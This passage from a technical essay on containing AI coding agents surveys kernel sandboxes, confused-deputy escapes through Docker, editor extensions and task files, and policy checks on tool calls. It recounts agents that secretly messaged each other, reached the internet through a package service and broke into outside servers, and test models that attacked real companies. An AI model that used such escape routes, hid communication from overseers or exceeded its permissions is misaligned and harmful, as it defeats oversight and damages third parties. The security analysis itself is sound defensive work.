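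Provos had anticipated such races, and the 2003 design replaced the arguments with checked copies in kernel memory, which the program could read but not change. However, Watson describes Systrace as putting its copies in a reserved part of the process's own memory, where other threads could alter them. CerbNG marked the memory read-only during a call, but its implementation also had flaws.

Protecting the text of a file name doesn't prevent the races over links and folders that Garfinkel described, because the same name can come to refer to a different file. GNU's warning about redirected deletions concerns this kind of race.

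### Checking where the kernel already has the file

The remedy Watson considers most flexible is to move the check into the kernel's handling of the call. The kernel copies the path once, follows any links to a particular file, runs the check on that file, and then opens or deletes that same file. The check no longer needs its own copy of the name or its own code for interpreting paths. Garfinkel's dup2 error can't occur either, because the check receives the socket itself rather than a number to look up in a separate record.

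Linux security modules work this way, and so does TrustedBSD, the framework in FreeBSD and macOS on which Apple built Seatbelt. Watson cautions that such frameworks make it possible to avoid races but do not guarantee it. TrustedBSD keeps an object locked during the check so that nothing can change the object. NetBSD's framework can consult an outside program, so it cannot hold some of those locks during the check. A policy that needs a slow or complicated judgement, such as one from a language model, would face the same difficulty.

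Namespaces largely avoid the question of what a name refers to, because they hide the forbidden resource from the process. If a process has no network connection, the sandbox doesn't need to check which addresses the process requests. Garfinkel similarly recommended in 2003 giving a program its own copy of a sensitive resource where possible, since refusing access might break the program.

The older mistake recurs in new tools. Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, found that security monitors often read arguments at the start of a call, before the kernel has made its own copy. The recommended fix is again to read them later, inside the kernel. This isn't always possible, because for some calls the kernel has no suitable place to attach a monitor.

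### Calls that a monitor misses

Complete mediation requires a monitor to catch every system call, and recent research shows this is still hard to do quickly. The standard Linux tracing interface, ptrace, can intercept every call but slows programs greatly. Newer monitors run inside the program they watch and replace each instruction that makes a system call with a jump to their own code.

Gómez Moreno and colleagues examined two of these, zpoline and lazypoline, and found that neither catches every system call. The monitor is a library that the system loads when a program starts, and by the time it loads, even the simple command ls has made more than 100 system calls. If one program starts another with an empty list of environment variables, the second program never loads the monitor. The researchers first noticed this when one of their own harmless test programs accidentally started another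 program this way. The monitors can also mistake ordinary data for an instruction and corrupt it.

Their own system, K23, uses ptrace while the program starts and then switches to rewritten instructions. It rewrites instructions only at locations it recorded in earlier trial runs, and a slower kernel mechanism catches calls from anywhere else. Incomplete trial runs therefore make K23 slower but don't cause it to miss calls. In tests with two web servers and two databases, K23 kept about 98% of normal performance on average, compared with 57% for the slower mechanism alone.

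K23's monitor shares memory with the program it watches and relies on a separate mechanism to stop the program from tampering with the monitor's data. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues report in *Secpoline* that existing monitors of this type either lack such protection or restrict the monitor's code too severely for complex uses. For an agent that may run hostile code, a sandbox in the kernel is safer than a monitor in the same memory. K23 also works only on Linux and one family of processors.

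New system calls can also create gaps. Dileo describes how Tracee, a security monitor, followed the processes that a program created with the calls fork, vfork and clone. Tracee did not check for clone3, a newer version of clone that Linux had added, so it lost track of processes created with that call. A seccomp filter can examine the options of clone, which are plain numbers, but not those of clone3, which are stored in a structure in memory.

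In 2019, Linux added io_uring, an interface that lets a program request actions without making a separate system call for each one. The program writes a batch of requests into memory it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. A request can open or delete a file, or connect to a server. The program can make one call for the whole batch, and in one mode the kernel collects requests without any further call.

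This means a seccomp filter against connect doesn't run when a program requests a connection through io_uring. The filter can't inspect the request either, because the request sits in memory. The filter's author has to block io_uring entirely or accept that the filter doesn't cover those actions. If find used io_uring to delete the logs, a trace of system calls could contain no unlinkat lines. Landlock and other security modules still apply, because their checks run when the kernel uses the file or socket, however the request arrived. An empty network namespace still works for the same reason.

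### Covering any program, whatever started it

The main advantage of checking system calls is that the checks apply whichever tool the agent used and whatever language a script is in. For instance, a kernel sandbox around all of Gemini CLI would have blocked the shell route that Li and colleagues found. Such a sandbox needs no changes to the programs inside it and works even if they are hostile, which MIT counts as the approach's two big advantages.

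The limits also apply to whatever a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that Claude Code's sandbox covers scripts and other programs that a command launches, and OpenAI says the same of every process descended from a Codex command. These processes include build scripts and newly installed packages, whose behaviour is hard to predict from the command's text.

This coverage extends only to processes inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while the built-in file tools run outside it under separate permission rules. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or in a separate sandbox program that Anthropic provides.

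For the log task, such a boundary could permit writes only in /srv/build/logs. If somebody redirected find to another folder during its search, the kernel would refuse the deletions there. It would also prevent a script from a poisoned log file from erasing the user's home folder, even if nothing had flagged the script as malicious.

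## Sandboxes that held while harm was done outside them

Garfinkel listed a trusted helper outside the sandbox as one of the indirect paths. In 2026, researchers showed that several coding agents could use such helpers on developers' machines, and agents at OpenAI did so without anyone telling them to.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that mistakenly uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler stored in a system folder called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. One user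 named the billing file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The user's actions would have passed a check, because the user only ran a permitted compiler and typed a file name. The operating system did check the write that followed, but the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write in SYSX.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse file names in other folders, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to that folder. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

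Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, its own or the user's. A request to open the billing file with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different.

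Something similar could happen in the log task if the agent's sandbox permits writes only in /srv/build/logs, and a nightly backup program outside the sandbox runs any script called before-backup.sh that it finds there. If the agent writes a script with that name, it will run that night with the backup program's permissions, which may include deleting the company's archive. The sandbox would have recorded only a new text file in a permitted folder.

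### Seven findings in four coding agents

Developers' machines have many programs like that backup job. The security company Pillar Security spent several months looking for ways around the sandboxes of Codex, Gemini CLI and two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July, reports seven findings. In almost every case, the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or load.

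| Product | What the rules allowed | What happened outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Any operation that the macOS sandbox profile didn't forbid | A feature of the operating system ran a program | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker on the same machine | Docker opened up files outside the project | Only Cursor treated it as a flaw to fix |
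| Cursor | Changing the copy of Python inside a project | The editor's Python extension ran it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Writing Git's data in a folder not called .git | The editor's Git extension ran a command set there | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A Git command with a harmless name | The command's arguments gave it side effects | Fixed |
| Cursor | Writing a file of hooks (commands that run at set moments) | Cursor ran the hooks | Fixed |
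| Antigravity | Writing a file of editor tasks | The editor ran a task | Google lowered the severity |

Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes. Lists of forbidden operations can't keep up with everything an operating system offers. Project settings are often really programs. Lists of "safe" commands check a command's name but not its arguments. Privileged background programs run outside the sandbox.

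If the Docker finding counts once for each product, five of the nine cases led to a fix, four of them in Cursor. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user directly or get the user to trust a project with planted instructions. Google did not patch either one, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google seems to underestimate how likely an attack is, since developers open other people's projects all the time.

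Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff between programs, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The findings are demonstrations by researchers, which don't show how often real attackers use these routes. But the fixes and Google's classification confirm that the routes existed.

### A permitted write that became a program

The Python case is the clearest example. Python projects often have a *virtual environment*, a folder with its own copy of the Python program and the packages the project needs. When a user opens a project in Cursor, the Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for these folders and runs the copy of Python in each one to find out its version. Cursor's sandbox let agents write to these folders because they often have to create or change virtual environments. An agent could therefore replace the copy of Python with another program,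 and the extension would run that program with the user's full rights. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 3.1.2 as the first version without the flaw.

Forbidding writes to folders with the usual names, such as "venv", would not have helped. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that the extension recognises a virtual environment by the files it contains, whatever the folder is called. In Lisichkin's tests, the extension ran programs from folders called data_cache and build_output.

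Antigravity's file tools blocked writes outside the project, changes to Git's folder, and changes to some files in the editor's settings folder. But the list of protected names left out the file that defines *tasks*, which are commands the editor can run by itself when somebody opens the project. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case in which the editor's own task runner executes the command only after the user restarts the editor and reopens the project. A monitor that watched only the agent's session could record every step without finding a harmful one.

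In both cases the rule was about writing a file, while the effect that mattered was running a program. The write alone doesn't show whether a program will run, because the same bytes in the same place can be harmless on one machine and run as a program on another, depending on which editor and extensions the user has installed. In terms of the cost formula, "write a file in the project" covers many good executions and a few very bad ones, which differ in what other programs will do with the file. A kernel can supply the full path of every write, but somebody has to find out which paths matter, and the answer can change when an extension is updated.

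Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that an agent was never sandboxed if it can write what other systems will later read. That claim is too strong, since every coding agent writes code that somebody will eventually run. A sandbox still prevents immediate damage and gives the developer a chance to read the code first. The Python extension and the task runner remove this chance by running files automatically.

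### Docker as a deputy

The Docker finding depended on access to a socket rather than on a file that another program would run later. Docker runs software in *containers*, which are isolated environments. A background program called the Docker daemon manages them with administrator rights, and other programs on the same machine send it requests through the socket. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the daemon will share any folder on the machine with a container on request, so access to its socket amounts to administrator rights.

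Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI use the stricter kind of sandbox profile, which forbids everything it doesn't explicitly allow. They let the agent write only to the project and temporary folders. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found that an agent with network access could still ask the Docker daemon for access to the user's home folder, including private keys and browser data. The sandbox kept blocking the agent's own writes there, but it didn't control the daemon.

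Part of the problem is that the macOS sandbox treats connecting to a local socket as a network operation. A single permission for "network access" can therefore cover both downloading a package from a website and sending commands to a program with administrator rights. The sandbox can't distinguish between the two unless its profile also names the socket.

The three companies disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classified the finding as informational because its current permissions model blocks local sockets unless the user's settings allow them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already describes the risk. OpenAI is right that the problem requires a particular configuration, but a user who turns on network access to install packages probably doesn't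 expect to expose the home folder too.

### A package service with internet access

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere.

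The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. But some tasks required software packages, so the containers could reach Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that downloaded packages from the internet and stored copies. OpenAI's technical report says this arrangement was supposed to reduce contact with the outside.

From May onwards, agents left notes for each other as files in Artifactory, using the credentials OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. They didn't need a security flaw to do this. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but Artifactory gave them a shared place to write. In early July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents were passing messages again, this time in the names of folders.

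Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests to internet addresses of their choice. In one case from July 9, an agent had gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox, so that layer had failed, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet directly. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which the network controls allowed it to connect to as a permitted internal service.

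Over the following days, agents used login credentials they had found on the public internet and further flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the incident to violations of three principles it recommends. Mediation was incomplete, because the rule against direct connections didn't cover requests that the package service sent for the agents. The shared storage let information flow between runs that were supposed to be isolated. And contrary to least privilege, the agents could get general internet access when they needed only to fetch packages.

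Like Hardy's compiler, Artifactory had a permission that its callers lacked. But the compiler worked as designed, while the agents had to find new flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Passing along each caller's authority, as Hardy recommended, would not have helped once the agents controlled Artifactory. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only the package sites it needed might still have helped, because even a compromised Artifactory could not have contacted other addresses directly.

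The position paper argues that the incident shows an incomplete boundary. This is a weaker conclusion than the one some people draw from such incidents, that no sandbox can contain a sufficiently capable model. The paper admits that completing the boundary is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's models also attacked real companies during security tests, but no deputy was involved. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, which comprised seven test runs with four models. Each model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the environments, which an outside partner had built, left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model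 was allowed to attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
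- An internal research model broke into accounts at unrelated organisations and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

A simple network rule allowing connections only to the addresses of the exercise's own machines would have prevented all four incidents. The tests needed no other connections. Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The sentence "you have no internet access" could not replace such a rule because it did not block any connections.

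The choice of what to list matters, though. A rule listing the exercise machine's network address would have kept Opus 4.7 from reaching the real company, but a rule listing the target's name might have let it through. If the test had needed PyPI to install packages, a rule allowing that site could also have allowed the upload there. Telling an install from an upload takes a check that can read the request.

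The models' judgment was a separate failure. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, at least as a full account. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, editing the evidence to show more clearly that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

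Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model stopped, but it carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgment.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems. A rule about addresses works equally well for all three models because it doesn't depend on what the model believes.

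However, it works only if the task needs a few known destinations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Nothing was misconfigured, so a check would have needed a description of what the model was allowed to do at each site.

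### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to protect the files that other programs run. Adding Antigravity's task file to its list of protected names would take one line, but Lisichkin objects that the next such file would be missing from the list too. Allowing writes only to approved paths avoids this problem but requires constant maintenance, and Lisichkin expects that it "breaks real work the first week". For virtual environments, Lisichkin suggests protecting the files they consist of, whatever the folder's name. An agent could then no longer set up a Python project by itself, which is a routine part of its job.

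Developers can instead change the programs that run the files. Cursor could stop looking for copies of Python automatically, and Antigravity could refuse to run tasks that an agent wrote. Users would then have to choose their Python version or start tasks by hand. Limiting that inconvenience to risky files requires knowing who wrote each one, so Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a file came from the user, the agent or the original project. They also recommend asking the user before an agent changes anything that runs automatically, though each question interrupts the work.

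Moving the other programs inside the boundary removes the need to predict what they will run. If the Python extension has the same restrictions as the agent, the agent gains nothing by replacing the copy of Python that the extension runs. This is why some people run a whole coding agent in a container. That is harder when the agent needs its own Docker daemon, because containers share the machine's kernel and, according to Docker, can't safely isolate such an agent. Docker's product therefore gives each agent a small virtual machine with a separate daemon. Docker says the virtual machine starts in seconds, but the user has one more system to maintain and must put any keys or tools the agent needs inside it. The protection also ends if the user opens the finished project in an ordinary editor outside the virtual machine, since that editor may run the same files.

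A simpler option is to block access to the Docker daemon by default. AkitaOnRails did this in the sandbox tool AI-Jail, where users now have to turn on Docker access and receive a warning. This doesn't affect developers who don't use Docker, but those whose tests start containers have to choose between running the tests and keeping the sandbox boundary.

For a shared service such as Artifactory, the remedy is to treat it as part of the reference monitor. It would then have to meet Anderson's requirements, but a large commercial product with several unknown flaws is neither tamperproof nor small enough to verify. OpenAI first removed Artifactory from the research environment and blocked all outgoing connections. It has since been isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and putting a second, independent layer of network controls around them. In late August,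 OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

A smaller service that only serves stored copies of approved packages would be easier to verify. It should also be read-only for agents, so they can't leave each other messages. But an agent that needs a package nobody has approved would have to wait for a person to add it, or do without.

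## Checks on tool calls with named arguments

A sandbox can restrict which servers an agent contacts, but once it allows the mail service, it has no control over who receives the mail. The tool call contains the recipient. When the model in the log task wants to send its summary, the harness receives a message roughly like this:

```
{ "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "dana@example.net",
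                 "body": "Deleted 212 build logs ..." } }
```

The harness can compare a tool call with a policy before running any code. Because the tool's developer has declared each argument's name and type (text, number, list and so on), the check can reject malformed calls, and policy rules can refer to those names and types. The check can run in the harness or in a *gateway*, a separate program that passes calls between the harness and the tools. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agents, so one gateway can cover tools from several providers.

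### A rule for send_email

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose a policy language for such calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In their notation, leaving out the clause about what happens after a refusal, the company's rule for email might be:

```
allow send_email when { to match "^[^@]+@example\.com$" }
```

The pattern matches only a name followed by "@example.com". For each call, Progent collects the rules for that tool, tries the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. The address dana@example.net doesn't match the pattern, so Progent blocks the email. The agent receives an error message and can try again with another address. Progent checks calls without using a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

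This rule stops the email to the wrong Dana, but no similar rule would protect the audit records. The agent deletes them through the shell tool, with an argument that gives a folder and an age but no file names. A tool such as delete_logs that took a list of files would let a rule check every name. Tool designers therefore decide much of what a policy can express.

Progent's rule also doesn't mention who is making the call. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a place for that:

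```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"log-cleaner",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when { context.to like "*@example.com" };
```

The "principal" is the caller. Its identity has to come from a credential that the check can verify, because a manipulated model could output any agent's name.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes as the task proceeds. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether a change would allow any new call. If so, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, team chat and office work, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. On a second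 benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The planted instructions in these benchmarks are fixed, but a real attacker can keep rewriting them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this rewriting, with only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, only Progent also withstood the rewritten ones. Progent did less well in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which reran AgentDojo and found that 5.4% of attacks got past Progent, while the agent completed 82.1% of its ordinary tasks.

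### Rules that depend on earlier calls

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out that decisions in Cedar and similar languages are based mainly on the caller's identity and groups and the properties of the resource. But whether an email is acceptable can depend on what the agent read beforehand. The paper's monitor, FORGE, therefore keeps a graph of events, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

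The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. For the log task, a policy might include:

```
Influenced(x) :- FromOutsider(x).
Influenced(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Influenced(y).
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Influenced(a), CarriesSecret(a).
```

The first line marks anything an outsider wrote, such as a build log with a stranger's text in it. The second passes the mark on to everything that depends on a marked event, through any number of steps. A mark that follows data in this way is an *information-flow label*. The last line blocks an email if it has the mark, contains secret data and is going outside the company. The policy would need similar rules for secret data.

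FORGE has no access to the model's reasoning, so it treats each model message as depending on everything in the conversation so far. One untrusted document can therefore cause FORGE to mark all later calls as depending on untrusted content. Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside of this caution on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent that already had a simple defence of repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results.

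| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential calls after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules on each action and the origin of its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strictest policy describes a harmless email and a hijacked one the same way if both come after an untrusted document. The third policy also checks whether the user asked for the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. This finer description recovers more than half of the lost tasks with almost no loss of security, but the agent still completes about 21 percentage points fewer tasks than it does without either policy.

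FORGE did better on business rules. In a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the success rate rose with FORGE from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. When FORGE refuses a call, it returns the reason, so an agent that tries to cancel a non-refundable booking, for example, can try something else. In a drug-safety system with five cooperating agents, the agents made 40 unauthorised database queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all their answers were correct in both cases. FORGE can also enforce the order of steps. In one trial, a coding agent could publish its changes only after security scans had covered every recent edit.

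*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds limits on how often an agent may do something. Each permission has a quota, and every attempt uses one unit before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. If the quota for sending email is one, a planted instruction to "try again" can't produce a second email. The central part of Agenra is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The proofs show, for example, that no permission exceeds its quota. They don't cover the tools or the Python code that passes calls to the Lean part.

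Quotas make policies easy to break. Suppose a policy's first permission allows one email to Dana and its second allows one email to Erin, and Agenra counts each call against the first permission that fits. An administrator who wants to allow more widens the first permission to cover either person. If the agent now writes to Erin first, that email uses up the widened permission. The agent can then no longer write to Dana, which the old policy allowed, but it can write to Erin again, which the old policy forbade.

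Agenra can check whether a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this. Agenra approved all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. But a change can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every task but also permits a second email.

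The trials with live agents are weaker evidence for Agenra. Under attack, an unguarded agent using the model Qwen sent a confidential report without authorisation in 15 of 20 runs, and one using Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, but so did a simple check the researchers wrote by hand. Attacks also lowered task completion to 5 of 20 runs for Qwen and 10 of 20 for Hermes, with or without a guard. Agenra's advantage seems to be in maintaining policies safely over time rather than in stopping more attacks.

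A history should also include refused calls. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes an agent that tries to read a protected file and gets the answer "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The agent now knows the file exists and can pass this on in a permitted email, although no data left the file. Chinaei's monitor records the refusal and treats the next call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks in a small test, but we can't tell from three scenarios how many harmless calls it would also block.

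### Where an argument came from

The rule for send_email compares the recipient with a pattern. A rule can also restrict where the address comes from. In Agenra, a policy can leave the recipient unspecified at first, then accept only the address returned by a particular lookup in the company directory. The policy then rejects an address from a build log or web page, even if it looks plausible.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds the whole agent around this idea. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it has three parts:

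1. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and other trusted parts of the environment. It writes a short Python program for the task.
2. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text when the program needs it, for example to write a summary. It can't call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records which sources each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call.

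For the log task, the planning model might write:

```
old     = find_logs(folder="/srv/build/logs", min_age_days=30)
result  = delete_files(old)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these deletions", result)
dana    = find_contact("Dana")
send_email(to=dana.email, body=summary)
```

The program is complete before the agent reads any log. A planted instruction in a log file's name may distort the summary, but it can't add a second call to send_email. If the program contains a conditional, untrusted data can still determine which branch runs, but only among the branches the planner wrote.

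By the last line of the program, the interpreter has recorded that the body depends on file names from the log folder and that the address came from the contact list. A policy can require the address to come from the company directory. If the policy also accepts addresses from the user's own address book, the other Dana's address passes because it is a genuine entry, even though the user didn't mean that Dana.

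Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Later tests by other groups confirm the security but not the task completion:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
- *AgentSys* (2026) also found no successful attacks, with about 30% of tasks completed. This was less than half the rate of the same model, GPT-4o-mini, without a defence.
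- Hempel and colleagues found that 0.4% of attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed 40.4% of tasks, about half as many as Progent.

The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. The planner has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, which is hard for weaker models. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. In their test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python for the plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyse where information can flow. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

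CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Suppose one agent summarises the logs and asks a second agent, in plain language, to send the summary. The second agent's planner treats the whole message as its user's request, including any planted instruction that survived in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. A planted instruction in a database made the last agent send job applicants' details to an outside address. In their larger benchmark, 0.2% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without it. Passing the instruction and the data through separate channels reduced the success rate to zero.

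These tests used CaMeL without any rules about data, so they measured only the protection the fixed plan provides. An attacker can plant false facts instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of such attacks got past CaMeL with its usual data rules, and none got past a stricter mode that also tracks indirect influence.

### What the name and arguments leave out

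All these systems rely on a tool's name and arguments to describe what a call will do. That roughly works for send_email but much less well for general-purpose tools. For example, run_sql takes a database command as text, and that command can read one row or delete a whole table. Requiring the text to start with SELECT, the command for reading, doesn't prevent changes, because in some databases a SELECT can call a stored function that changes data. The effect of http_request depends on the service that receives the request, and even a request that only fetches a page can carry secrets in its web address.

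A mouse click gives a check even less information. The call click(x=640, y=410) might save a document or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Shi and colleagues suggest allowing clicks only in the region that an approved application occupies, but "Save" and "Delete" are often in the same window. Checking the screen's content is also unreliable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that manipulated images got past even a strict combination of checks that caused many false alarms.

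In terms of the cost formula, a general-purpose tool puts many good and bad executions under one description. Replacing it with narrow tools, such as cancel_order with an order number, divides those executions among separate descriptions. But an agent with only narrow tools can do only what someone foresaw, and much of the appeal of a coding agent is that it can improvise with a shell, the most general tool.

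A narrow tool can also do more than its declaration states. In a test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool for batches of operations with fewer effects than it had. Agenra allowed the call, and the tool carried out an undeclared deletion. The rules and the Lean code worked correctly, but they relied on a false declaration.

Free text is a problem even when a tool works as described. An email to the right Dana might include a password from one of the logs, or claim that the agent deleted only build logs when it also deleted audit records. A rule can search the body for strings that look like passwords, but it can't determine whether a summary is true. Agenra can require that the body come from an approved step that removes private fields, but its proofs don't show that this step catches every secret. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers, which were the only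 attacks that still took effect in FORGE's AgentDojo runs. Progent also can't stop an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to choose one permitted product over another.

Sometimes the check and the program that does the work interpret an argument differently. In April 2026, Pillar Security reported a flaw of this kind in Antigravity. Its file-search tool passed a search pattern to a separate search program. The tool's declaration treated the pattern only as text to look for, but the search program could read a suitably written pattern as one of its own options, so a search could run another program. Antigravity's secure mode was supposed to restrict what the agent could run, but the search tool's call ran before those restrictions applied.

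Janus had a similar problem when its own code interpreted file paths differently from the kernel. A narrower argument type would help here, such as one that rejects patterns starting with a hyphen, which usually introduces an option. Many command-line programs also accept a marker after which they no longer read arguments as options. Either fix has to match the program that finally receives the argument, so the tool's author needs to know in detail how that program parses its arguments. The missing secure mode is a separate error that leaves an unmediated path, which a better argument type would not close.

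Other actions never reach the check as tool calls. Progent can run as a gateway, which requires no changes to the agent, but then it misses tools built into the agent that don't use MCP. Installing it inside the agent's code covers those tools too. FORGE also intercepts web requests from two common Python libraries, but not network connections that a program opens directly. Each additional route an action can take needs its own interception code.

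Hempel and colleagues conclude that complete mediation at this level is an assumption about how the agent is set up, and that the check can't guarantee it. The assumption may hold for an office assistant with a dozen narrow tools, but it fails for a coding agent that can write and run its own scripts.

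## Checks on the text of shell commands

A coding agent runs scripts, compilers and tests through its shell tool. The tool's single argument is a program written in Bash, the usual shell on Linux. The program can contain variables, loops and conditions, so a permission rule about this argument is a rule about source code.

The text of a command includes some details that are missing at the kernel level. In the log task, a rule that approves only the exact command with "-mtime +30" would hold back a mistaken version with "+3", which a rule about system calls would let through. But the exact rule would still let the approved command delete the audit records.

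### Allow, ask and deny lists

Coding agents usually sort commands with three lists, as Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe. A denylist blocks commands outright, an allowlist lets commands run without a question, and everything else goes to the user or to a model that acts as judge. In Claude Code, a few such rules might be:

```
deny:   Bash(git push *)
ask:    Bash(git clean *)
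allow:  Bash(npm run *)
allow:  Bash(git log *)
```

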